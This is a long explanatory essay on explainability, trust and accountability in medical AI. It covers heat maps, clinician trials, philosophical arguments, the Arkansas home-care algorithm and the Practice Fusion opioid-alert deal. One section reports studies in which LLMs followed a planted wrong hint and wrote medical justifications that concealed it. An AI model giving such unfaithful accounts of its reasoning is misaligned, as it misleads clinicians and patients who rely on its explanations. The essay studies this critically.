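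For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the areas that most influenced the output. In the kind that Zech and colleagues used, the network scores each square of the image for how strongly it detected various visual patterns there. The method multiplies each score by that pattern's weight for the diagnosis and adds up the results. If two patterns have weights of 2 and −1, a square with scores of 3 and 1 gets 5 and appears bright, while a square with scores of 1 and 2 gets 0 and stays dark.

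A heat map therefore shows where the model found evidence but not what that evidence was. A bright patch over the lung could mean that the model detected an infection, or that it detected the texture of images from a particular scanner. Since most squares of an NIH X-ray could reveal which hospital it came from, a map that highlights the lungs doesn't rule out a shortcut. Some maps may reveal little about the model. *RoentMod* (2025) cites research showing that heat maps can look nearly identical after a model's parameters are replaced with random numbers, which suggests that these maps mostly trace features of the image such as edges.

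### Would a simpler model do?

Hospitals could avoid some of these problems by using interpretable models, which a person can follow from input to output. The Braden scale and a short decision tree are both examples. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for using such models in high-stakes decisions. She points out that an explanation that matched an opaque model perfectly could replace the model, so an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere.

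Many researchers believe that interpretability costs accuracy. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, trace this view to, among others, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which stated in 2016 that the best-performing methods are often the least explainable. The philosopher Alex John London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice" unless it brings patients some other benefit. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and London thinks patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor can explain it. (Whether opacity is wrong in itself is a question for the next section.)

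Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that a model's accuracy helps patients only through how clinicians use its advice. With the figures from the earlier break-even example, an opaque model that was right 90% of the time would add 5 points to a clinician's accuracy on average. An interpretable model that was right only 87% of the time would add 6.1 points if its users caught enough errors to halve the loss from wrong advice. That may well not happen, because people don't necessarily check a model just because they can.

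It is also uncertain how much accuracy a simpler model would lose. Epic's second sepsis model is more complex and more accurate than its first, but Epic also changed the target and the training data, so the improvement may have little to do with complexity. Tests can also overstate the accuracy of an opaque model that has learned a shortcut, as they did with the pneumonia detector.

A trade-off between accuracy and transparency is most plausible for images, where the evidence is a pattern across thousands of pixels. It is less obvious for a score computed from entries in a patient's record, which already have names and meanings. A hospital considering an opaque model for such a score should ask how a simple model performs on the same patients.

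### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read about real patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with it, including three with a deliberately biased model. Half the participants also saw heat maps.

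The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that rated pneumonia as likely whenever a patient was 80 or older. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age well outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
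| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to the participants' 73.0% accuracy without AI. With the biased model, participants who saw heat maps were 2.3 percentage points more accurate than those who didn't, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The heat maps may have helped somewhat, but they did not undo the harm from the biased model.

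This should have been an easy test for heat maps, because they highlighted bones when the question was about lungs. Yet many clinicians did not act on the evidence on their screens. Jabbour says that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of participants were unaware that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, so many may not have known what to look for. A shortcut that relied on the scanner would have been even harder to spot, because the heat maps could have highlighted the lungs.

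Results from other trials are mixed. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring describe a 2024 experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only the model's output. They were also better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, as explanations are meant to help people do.

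*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a less encouraging trial. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans without AI, then with a model's prediction, then with a heat map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction. Adding the heat map raised it only to 88.5%, a further increase that chance could explain. The reviewers rated just eight of the studies they found, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. One of those eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians said they understood and trusted heat maps, but their answers don't show that the maps improved their decisions.

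A different approach is to give clinicians something they can check. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, June 2026) compared two versions of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons in steps. The "agentic" version could search the literature, analyse images and use clinical calculators, and it showed the results. The other could only reason. In one case, a woman with poorly controlled asthma had a racing heart. The reasoning-only version recommended adenosine, the standard drug. The agentic version also considered adenosine at first, but found a guideline warning against it in asthma and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician could look up that guideline without knowing how the model works.

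Three physicians reviewed 315 cases and preferred the agentic version's reasoning in 84.1% of them. They also ranked the final answers from both versions and an older model, GPT-4o, by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked the agentic answer first in 154 cases, and it was wrong in 49 of those.

Yan and colleagues treat these 49 cases as over-reliance. They make up 23.9% of the agentic version's wrong answers, compared with 27.4% for the reasoning version. But the physicians had to rank one of the three answers first even if all three were wrong, so these figures don't measure how often they would have acted on bad advice. The agentic version was also right more often (34.9% of cases compared with about 22%), so the physicians may have preferred it partly because its answers were better. The study shows that physicians like to see sources, but it doesn't establish that seeing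 them protects physicians from bad advice. Yan and colleagues also note that how the model chooses when to use a tool, and which one to use, remains opaque.

### When an LLM gives its own reasons

An LLM can generate a plain-language explanation of its answer, usually as a series of steps called a chain of thought. Researchers call such an explanation faithful if it matches how the model produced the answer. A chain of thought can be fluent and medically sound without being faithful, and a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it is faithful.

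In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The models answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a hint that named a wrong option as the correct one.

| | Chose the wrong option in the hint | Mentioned the hint in the explanation |
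|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | Almost never |

The models had mostly answered correctly before, so the hint clearly changed their answers. A doctor who read the explanations from ChatGPT or Gemini would have found medical reasons for an answer that came from the hint. In a hospital, the hint could be a mistaken diagnosis in a referral letter. (Answers can also omit the influence of an advertisement, as a later section describes.) Claude also followed the hint but disclosed it, which gave a reader at least a chance to notice.

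Other researchers test faithfulness by removing the evidence that a model cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 exam questions and had them list the clinical concepts behind each answer. The researchers then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The answer changed only 23.3% of the time. Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test on the passages their models quoted, and only about 10% of the deletions made a difference.

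These low figures are weaker evidence than they seem. A doctor who diagnoses a heart attack from chest pain, an electrocardiogram and a blood test would probably make the same diagnosis without one of them, and would still be honest in citing all three. Bolla and colleagues found that deletions mattered less when the model's original answer was correct (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%). They suspect that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But models also tend to be right when a question contains many clues to the same answer, and then no single clue is essential.

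Their comparison between models is harder to explain away. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but the concepts they cited overlapped by only 8.8%. So a doctor who gets the same answer from a second LLM has not confirmed the first one's reasons.

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether models' written reasoning changes when the question does. They changed clinical details, such as a patient's age or the severity of an illness, and tested 14 models, most of them small or old. In 72.9% of cases, the answer stayed the same and the reasoning did not mention the new detail. For example, they asked one model which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, then asked about the chronic form. The model still explained how to treat acute mountain sickness.

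Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. But reasoning that describes a different illness from the one in the question can't be a reliable account of how the model answered it. Xu and colleagues also found that the models were about as accurate when they answered without writing out any steps, so the steps seem to have contributed little to accuracy on these questions. They might matter more on problems that a model can't solve without them.

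A clinician can still learn something from an LLM's stated reasons. She can check whether the patient has the symptom mentioned, or whether the guideline is described accurately. These checks help her judge whether the answer is well supported, even if the model reached it some other way.

### Are post hoc explanations worth having?

Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2021) that clinicians should not rely on current explanations for decisions about individual patients. An explanation may account for a model's output without giving a doctor any reason to accept it, and it can create the impression that the model reasons as a person would. The three researchers would rather have developers test models rigorously, including at outside hospitals.

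Boris Babic and colleagues go further, calling post hoc explanations "fool's gold" because they satisfy a user's wish to understand without providing real understanding. Some experiments support this worry. Malin Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content could produce about as much trust as genuine ones, and Mor Vered and colleagues found that explanations sometimes increased automation bias.

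Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a model does, but deny that this makes them useless. Scientists learn from simplified models that are literally false. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found that explanations helped people predict how a system's output would change with its input, which is a practical kind of understanding. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also recommend combining explanations with facts about how developers built and tested the tool. They add that doctors rely on what human experts say, even though experts often misdescribe their own reasoning.

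The comparison with human experts is not very reassuring, because the physicians in Gaube and colleagues' study often failed to reject bad advice from either source. The defence is strongest on the narrower point that an approximate explanation can help, as it did in Senoner's experiment. Jabbour's trial shows that it may not, so developers need to test each explanation on the people who will use it, including cases where the model is wrong.

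Explanations may be more useful to the people who audit a model than to those who use it at the bedside. A single heat map might look odd for innocent reasons, and a radiologist sees only one at a time, while an auditor can compare hundreds. Zech and colleagues used heat maps this way when they found that their network was picking up the metal markers.

Auditors need such methods because testing at outside hospitals can miss some shortcuts. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the patient's chest, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead of the collapse. Zech and colleagues point out that a shortcut based on common medical practice may work well at other hospitals too. The model could pass every test and then miss collapsed lungs in emergency patients who don't have a drain yet. A heat map that highlighted the drain in many X-rays would reveal the shortcut.

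## Can care rest on a system whose reasoning nobody can inspect?

An auditor who compares hundreds of heat maps might discover that a model detects chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. The patient can't do this, and her doctor rarely has the time or the data. Several philosophers conclude that clinicians shouldn't defer to such systems, even accurate ones. Their arguments differ in detail but have roughly the same structure:

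1. People in care depend on their carers and are vulnerable to them.
2. They are justified in depending on a carer only if the carer is competent, acts for their good and can give reasons when asked.
3. An opaque system cannot give its reasons.
4. A clinician who defers to an opaque system cannot give its reasons either.

If all four premises are true, deferring to an opaque system makes care less trustworthy. Almost everyone accepts that people in care are vulnerable. Critics dispute whether carers need to give reasons, whether human experts can give them, and whether a clinician could answer for a tool in some other way.

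### What trust in care depends on

The first two premises draw on philosophers writing about trust between people. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) starts from the fact that nobody can look after everything they value alone. We need help with our health, our children and our safety, and anyone close enough to help could also harm us. A woman who gives a home-care worker her front-door key has to accept that risk to get any help.

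For Baier, trusting people means relying on their competence and their willingness to look after something one cares about. This is more than predicting what they will do. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed their trust. A trusted person also has limited discretion. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however good his intentions.

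This account supports the demand for competence and goodwill, but it does not clearly require carers to give reasons. Baier thinks people often trust without examining why, and warns that trust "may not endure inspection of its roots". But she proposes that a relationship of trust is morally decent only if it could survive each side learning what the other relies on. A care home that counts on its residents being too frightened to complain would fail this test, because residents who realised this would have a reason to speak up.

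The demand for reasons comes more from the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who asks how people can place trust well, which sometimes means refusing it. REF's *O'Neill 1*, a summary of her work for Britain's assessment of university research, quotes her view that people need some sense of others' "competence, honesty and reliability in the relevant matters". In *A Point of View*, a BBC essay, she adds that these qualities are hard to judge because untrustworthy people withhold or manipulate the evidence. We manage fairly well in everyday life because we can check and challenge what others tell us.

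Asking for reasons is only one way to check on a carer. A patient choosing a surgeon might learn more from the surgeon's past results than from anything the surgeon says. So neither philosopher quite establishes that a carer with an excellent record must also be able to explain each decision.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it. He compares a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine every Monday with a patient in chronic pain who relies on his family doctor, who has supported him for 15 years. Both expect someone to behave in a certain way, but only the patient trusts that person.

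Philosophers explain the difference in several ways. Baier and Karen Jones point to goodwill, while Russell Hardin says that a person you trust must take your interests into account because they are yours. Hardin wrote that he would not, in the usual sense, trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests. On another view, trusting a doctor places an obligation on the doctor, who deserves blame for failing to meet it. If a program's mistake kills a patient, it makes no sense to blame the program. People would hold its designers, the hospital or the supervising clinician responsible.

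Hatherley worries that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis and choosing treatment, doctors will have a duty to defer to it, and patients will depend on something that has no concern for them.

Hatherley's argument applies to transparent tools as well as opaque ones. Anyone can redo the Braden scale's sum, but the scale has no goodwill either. If he is right, replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one would not make the tool any more trustworthy in his sense. His argument is a reason to keep a person in charge of care, whatever kind of tool that person uses.

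Others define trust in a way that allows people to trust machines. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, adopt Andrea Ferrario and colleagues' definition that trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while checking less on whatever makes it reliable. They regard automation bias as the moment when a clinician slips from monitored reliance into this kind of trust. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* reports another minimal definition, agreed on by a panel of international experts, that trusting an AI system means giving it discretionary power over a specific task.

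The dispute is partly about words, but the amount of discretion a system has makes a practical difference. A sepsis score that prompts a nurse to visit the bedside has almost none, so its lack of goodwill hardly matters. A program that sets how many hours of help a disabled person receives has a great deal of discretion, unless someone with the power to change the result reviews it.

### What does a doctor owe the patient?

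A second version of the argument concerns what doctors owe to patients. Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, imagine Alice, who has advanced cancer and months to live. She wants to live until her granddaughter is born, in about six months. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy is the better option, but an algorithm recommends palliative care, which aims at comfort. Bob can't explain the algorithm's recommendation. He knows that it is designed to maximise quality-adjusted life-years, a measure that gives less weight to time spent in poor health. He also knows that its recommendations lead to better results on average than doctors' unaided judgment, so he recommends palliative care.

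Some invented figures show how this could go wrong for Alice.

| | Expected survival | Weight for quality of life | Quality-adjusted months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy | 8 months | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Palliative care | 4 months | 0.9 | 3.6 |

On these figures, palliative care is the better option, and Alice will probably die before the birth. The calculation is correct, but it gives no weight to the event she cares about most. The recommendation might instead rest on a reason that Alice would accept. Perhaps chemotherapy would cause her more pain than she could bear, or would not keep her alive for six months. Neither she nor Bob can tell whether the algorithm took such a reason into account or simply left out the birth.

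Muralidharan and colleagues argue that a treatment must fit the patient's values and that the patient must be able to see why it fits. They support the second requirement with the case of a doctor who says, in effect, "Trust me, I've known you for thirty years and this is the best option for you." The doctor is right, and the patient has good grounds to believe it, but they object that the doctor has taken over a decision that belongs to the patient. They think an opaque algorithm threatens to do the same, and they call this machine paternalism.

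Making the algorithm transparent would not be enough, because a list of the factors that most influenced the recommendation would not show Alice how palliative care serves her aims. Entering her preferences beforehand would not necessarily help either, because no questionnaire can cover every event that might matter to someone.

Alice mainly lacks the forecasts behind the recommendation. If the tool gave her chance of being alive in six months and her likely level of pain under each treatment, she and Bob could weigh survival against pain themselves. They could do this even if nobody could explain how the model made the forecasts, as long as the forecasts were well calibrated for patients like her. Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly argue in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* that lack of choice rather than opacity threatens a patient's autonomy. They say a tool should rank several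 suitable treatments, with information about their risks and side effects.

This would not remove every hidden value. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that even a diagnostic algorithm may have built-in assumptions about what counts as a healthy or normal body. But a patient can question a list of forecasts much more easily than a single instruction.

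Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that doctors need to be able to explain diagnoses as well as treatments. A patient who receives an upsetting diagnosis may deny it if the doctor can't say what it is based on. Patients who get answers to their questions are more likely to follow their treatment. A doctor who doesn't know why a drug was suggested may not know which remedies for its side effects would interfere with it.

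Chan allows two uses of opaque systems. A doctor may use one as a "co-pilot", much as a writer uses a spellchecker, if the doctor can independently confirm its suggestions. Patients in desperate situations may also consent to the use of an opaque system, because they have little to lose.

The co-pilot rule works well when a good answer is hard to think of but easy to check, as when a blood test can confirm a rare disease the doctor hadn't considered. The rule works badly when the system is much better than the doctor and its answers can't be checked quickly. Chan says a doctor who still disagrees with the system after consulting a colleague may follow their own judgment. But MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system described earlier, was right far more often than physicians in simulated cases. A doctor who overruled such a system at every disagreement would misdiagnose many patients in order to give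 diagnoses the doctor could explain. It seems better to follow Chan's other suggestion and tell the patient about the disagreement, explain that the system is opaque, and let the patient decide.

### Is a proven record enough?

Alex John London thinks results matter more than reasons. Besides aspirin, he points to lithium, which doctors prescribe to stabilise mood although nobody is certain how it works. The history of breast surgery also supports him. For decades surgeons removed the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, and they could give patients a clear reason: taking out more tissue would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that smaller operations worked just as well.

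Chan replies that a doctor who prescribes lithium still knows why she is prescribing it to this patient. The patient has unstable moods, and lithium helped people with that condition in trials. A doctor following an opaque recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient led to it.

Lithium and an opaque tool do differ, but less than Chan suggests. A lithium trial shows that the drug works on average for similar people, not why it should work for a particular patient. A trial of an opaque tool can show the same about following the tool's advice. But every patient in the lithium trial's treatment group took the same drug, while an opaque tool may recommend something different for each patient. A good average could therefore hide a kind of patient for whom the tool's advice is usually bad.

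Durán and Jongsma provide a theory of when a record is good enough, which they call computational reliabilism. It adapts an idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, that a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. A doctor can therefore be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works. In their example, staff may believe the chemotherapy dose that a program calculates because the program is reliable. The formal version, from earlier work by Durán and Nico Formanek, compares two probabilities:

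$$P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{reliable process}) > P(\text{next results trustworthy} \mid \text{unreliable process, lucky so far})$$

In words, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy than those of an unreliable system that has merely been lucky. The formula doesn't say how much more likely, or how to tell the two systems apart. For that, Durán and Formanek list four indicators of reliability:

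- verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which tests whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- a history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgment of experts in the field

A high test score alone is not enough to justify relying on a system. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a neural network that two computer scientists trained on more than 1,850 identity photographs to separate criminals from non-criminals. It achieved an AUROC of 0.954. When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had found a real pattern in the original photographs. Durán nevertheless denies that facial features could justify anyone in believing that a person is a criminal. He therefore looks beyond technical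 performance to the scientific practices behind an algorithm and to scrutiny by a wider community of experts.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish between believing a result and acting on it. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once to be safe, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the result, but the algorithm's reliability can't settle which doctor is right.

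*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines computational reliabilism as the view that someone is justified in accepting a system's output for a task if and only if the system is reliable for that task. An awkward consequence is that whether a nurse is justified depends on facts she may have no access to. Epic reported a favourable AUROC for its first sepsis model, and hundreds of hospitals used it, so a nurse could easily have thought it was reliable. The University of Michigan's test suggested it was not. O'Neill asked how people can place trust well, and for that they need evidence they can get hold of.

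A reliable algorithm can also become unreliable. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that correctly learns to expect severe cancer in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory closes and the danger disappears, so the algorithm starts to overestimate how serious these patients' cancers are. Some have operations they don't need, and nobody notices, because a patient who recovers after an unnecessary operation looks just like one whose life was saved by surgery. The researchers argue that only randomised trials would reveal the error. Someone who could see that the algorithm used postcodes might think to ask about the factory.

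Durán and Jongsma themselves suggest adding transparency to the list of indicators. A proven record can justify relying on a tool whose reasoning is hidden. But the record has to be recent, independent and drawn from similar patients, and few of the tools described so far have such a record.

### Are human experts any less opaque?

A radiologist may recognise a tumour at a glance and be unable to say how. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that depending on experts whose reasoning we can't follow is a normal part of knowing anything. The education researchers Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi apply this to AI. As Hanhart and Zohar describe their view, human judgment is about as hard to trace as an algorithm's, so students should learn to work with opaque systems instead of trying to see how they reach their results. People also invent reasons for their judgments after making them. If reasoning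 that can't be traced makes an algorithm unfit for care, it should count against doctors too.

Hanhart and Zohar accept that human expertise is opaque too, but see three differences between it and machine learning. The most important is that a colleague can be questioned and held responsible. A radiologist who can't explain why a nodule looks malignant can still listen to an objection, look again and change her mind. She also belongs to a profession that punishes incompetence.

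They illustrate this with a study by Sarah Lebovitz and colleagues, who observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a teaching hospital. Only the radiologists reading chest CT scans examined the tool's output closely and worked out how it related to their own reading. Those in the other two departments either accepted it without scrutiny or dismissed it. When the tool marked something unexpected on a CT scan, a radiologist could scroll through neighbouring slices, change the contrast and compare earlier scans, whereas radiologists reading a single X-ray of a hand had almost nothing to check.

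This result only partly supports the argument against opaque systems. None of the tools could answer questions, but some radiologists had other evidence and used it to check what the tool had marked. For an ordinary diagnosis, being able to check an answer may matter more than being told how the tool reached it.

A second difference is in the pattern of errors. One radiologist's mistakes come from her own fatigue and blind spots, while a model tends to fail on the same kinds of patient everywhere. Suppose two radiologists each miss 10% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss only about 1%. If two hospitals use the same model, and it misses 10%, a second reading at the other hospital will find none of them. (Real radiologists fall somewhere in between, because some cancers are hard for everyone to see.)

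Hanhart and Zohar add that an algorithm's accuracy describes a population, while a clinician has to make a decision for one person. This is the weakest of the three differences, because the same is true of drug trials and blood tests, and clinicians always have to judge whether general evidence applies to a particular patient.

LLMs complicate the comparison because a doctor can question one and get a fluent answer. Such answers are unreliable accounts of how the model works, as the previous section described, but people's accounts of their own thinking can be unreliable too. The more lasting difference is that a radiologist is responsible for her answers and knows she can lose her job or licence over a careless one.

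### Who answers for the tool's advice?

Even if a doctor can't explain a recommendation, she may be able to explain why she used the tool. Durán and Jongsma compare AI with an MRI scanner. Few doctors could fully explain how a scanner produces its images, but they understand enough to take responsibility for using one. In the same way, a hospital could tell a patient what it tested a sepsis model on, why it chose the threshold for an alert and how often the alerts are wrong.

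Hanhart and Zohar distinguish between trusting the people behind a tool and relying on its output. People can trust the developers who chose the training data, the regulator that approved the tool and the hospital that bought it, because each can break a commitment and answer for it. They can only rely on the tool's output for a particular patient, and only as far as someone has validated it. Hanhart and Zohar warn against inferring one from the other. A resident may have good reason to trust the makers and regulators of an eye-screening system and still not know whether to accept its result for a patient whose photograph is barely sharp enough. People interviewed for *I don’t think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of software for diagnosing rare diseases, similarly said that trust in the people behind a tool matters, but that the tool also has to perform well.

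Justifying the choice of a tool is enough for some decisions but not others. If a woman asks why a nurse is taking her blood, the nurse can reasonably answer that a well-tested program flagged a risk of infection and the blood test will show whether it was right. If Alice asks why she should give up chemotherapy, Bob can't reasonably answer that the program has a good record, because he would be like the doctor who says "trust me" after thirty years. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of this debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against every medical AI system that lacks an explanation.

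Someone must also have the power to correct mistakes. Hanhart and Zohar note that nurses and technicians have less freedom than doctors to question the systems they all use. They suggest that before buying a diagnostic system, a hospital should ask what clinicians will be able to do if they doubt one of its results.

### Home-care hours in Arkansas

A programme in Arkansas shows what happens when nobody in contact with the people affected can explain a decision or change it. The state pays for helpers so that disabled and older people can live at home instead of in an institution. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their own judgment to set the number of hours. The state's Department of Human Services then began using an algorithm to set the hours. Nurses now filled in a long questionnaire, and software used about 60 of the answers to place each person in a category with a fixed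 number of hours.

Colin Lecher reported on the results in The Verge in 2018. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needs help to get out of bed and eat, had her care cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, said that when people asked why they had lost hours, the nurses told them, "It's not me; it's the computer." He argued that people couldn't effectively challenge a cut when they couldn't find out what had gone into it.

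De Liban's clients sued, and the litigation exposed errors in the system. The company that installed the software had used a version that did not account for diabetes. The software also handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly giving them too few hours. Answers to the questionnaire could also be misleading. One assessor recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person was an amputee.

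The state defended the algorithm as fairer than leaving decisions to nurses, who could give different numbers of hours to people with similar needs. This is a serious argument, and Porter makes it for fixed rules in welfare. But a rule protects people from favouritism only if someone can check that officials have applied it correctly.

In 2017 the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld an order that stopped the department from using the system to cut the hours of a group of plaintiffs. The following year a state judge, Wendell Griffen, struck down the rule that had introduced it. Both decisions were based on the department's failure to give the public proper notice of the change, and neither established that an algorithm has to be explainable.

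The Arkansas algorithm used rules written by people, not machine learning, and an expert with a copy could work through them by hand. It was opaque because the state used it without the recipients or nurses knowing the rules. The state already had an interpretable model, and that did not prevent the problem. It helped that lawyers could demand the rules and question the people responsible for them. If the system had been a large neural network, the lawyers could still have found results that looked wrong, but they would have had much more trouble tracing them to a mistake about diabetes.

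The case also shows a limit of computational reliabilism. A hospital can check a diagnosis against a later biopsy, but no such test exists for the right number of hours of help. That number depends on how much a person's independence is worth and how much the state is willing to pay. Without a correct answer, a program can't build a track record of being right. Much of the justification for trusting it therefore has to come from the reasons for its decisions, rather than from a track record as with a diagnostic tool.

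The insurer UnitedHealth faces similar questions over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In 2023, the news site STAT reported that managers at naviHealth, the UnitedHealth company that makes the program, had told staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. That November, patients' families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota, alleging that it used the program to cut off payment against doctors' advice. The company says that the program is only a guide and that its doctors decide on coverage under Medicare's rules.

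The families claim that the program has an error rate of 90%, because the company or a judge reversed about nine in ten of the denials that patients appealed. By their own account, however, only about 0.2% of patients appeal. That is two of every 1,000 who lose their coverage, and those two presumably have unusually strong cases or determined relatives. Their appeals can't establish how often the other 998 decisions were wrong, though the high reversal rate suggests that many people may have given up care they were entitled to.

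In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but let two go ahead, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. Both depend on whether the company followed its own insurance documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians made the decisions. The judge did not decide whether they had.

### What patients want explained

The philosophers make claims about what patients need, but evidence about what patients ask for is limited. London's view that people care more about whether a treatment works has some support. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who discuss a question before giving their views. The juries were less inclined to put interpretability ahead of accuracy in health care than in other fields. Durán and Jongsma cite a few interview studies in which patients' reasons for accepting medical AI included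 its reliability, better diagnosis, proper training for doctors and a doctor's continued involvement.

In a 2021 survey by Thomas Ploug and colleagues, Danish adults chose between imaginary hospitals that used AI in different ways. They gave the most weight to whether a doctor had final responsibility for treatment, and the second most to whether the AI's decisions could be explained.

These findings are compatible if patients want someone to answer their questions more than they want an account of the software. Chan cites communication research consistent with this, which found that patients have more faith in a doctor who admits to not knowing something and promises to find out than in one who brushes the question aside. One stem cell transplant survivor recalled that when she and her family didn't get the information they wanted, they felt the doctors were deliberately hiding things.

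The explanation people want probably also depends on what they stand to lose. A juror assessing a hypothetical scanner may reasonably care most about its accuracy. Someone in Tammy Dobbs's position wants to know which questionnaire answers cut her help by 24 hours a week, and whether the nurse wrote them down correctly.

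## How can sponsors exploit clinicians' trust in decision support?

The errors in the Arkansas algorithm seem to have been honest mistakes, but a tool can also mislead because someone paid for it to do so. In 2020 Practice Fusion, a health records company in San Francisco, admitted taking money from an opioid manufacturer to design an alert that would increase sales of the manufacturer's drugs. Some newer tools answer doctors' questions for free and earn their money from drug advertising. This is a conflict of interest, which is much less serious than fraud. Experiments have shown that advertisements can sway the recommendations of large language models, though there is no known case of a company exploiting this in patient care.

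### The Practice Fusion case

Practice Fusion gave doctors its records software for free. According to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors* (2020), advertising supported the software, which spread to roughly 30,000 practices. The company also earned money by creating alerts for drug companies. The alerts appeared while a doctor had a patient's record open and suggested a test or assessment.

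The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which Practice Fusion accepted as true in its agreement with prosecutors, describes how one such alert came about. In autumn 2013, the company began talks with "Pharma Co. X", an opioid manufacturer that the Department of Justice named in later charges as Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The two companies first discussed a tool that would check patients for a history of substance abuse before they started long-term opioids. They dropped that idea and developed an alert to sell more of Purdue's extended-release opioids, which release the drug slowly over many hours. These are more dangerous than immediate-release opioids, and Purdue made more money from them.

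By March 2015 doctors had become wary of high doses, and the average dose of Purdue's leading product was falling. Practice Fusion's staff saw this as a sales opportunity. They proposed an alert aimed at patients who had never taken opioids or were taking the immediate-release kind. They forecast internally that Purdue would gain 2,777 patients and between $8.5 million and $11.3 million in revenue. The staff left the expected return out of the written proposal and planned to explain it in person. They also offered to run a study alongside the alert, partly to make the deal look like a medical project.

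Purdue's marketing department paid nearly $1 million for the alert, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. Practice Fusion's clinical staff drafted it. A Practice Fusion sales director and Purdue's director of online marketing, neither of them a physician, then proposed changes that would make prescriptions more likely. In January 2016, for example, the marketing director asked for a checkbox for doctors to record that they had started an extended-release opioid. Purdue's staff thought this would prompt doctors to reconsider the patient's treatment at a later visit.

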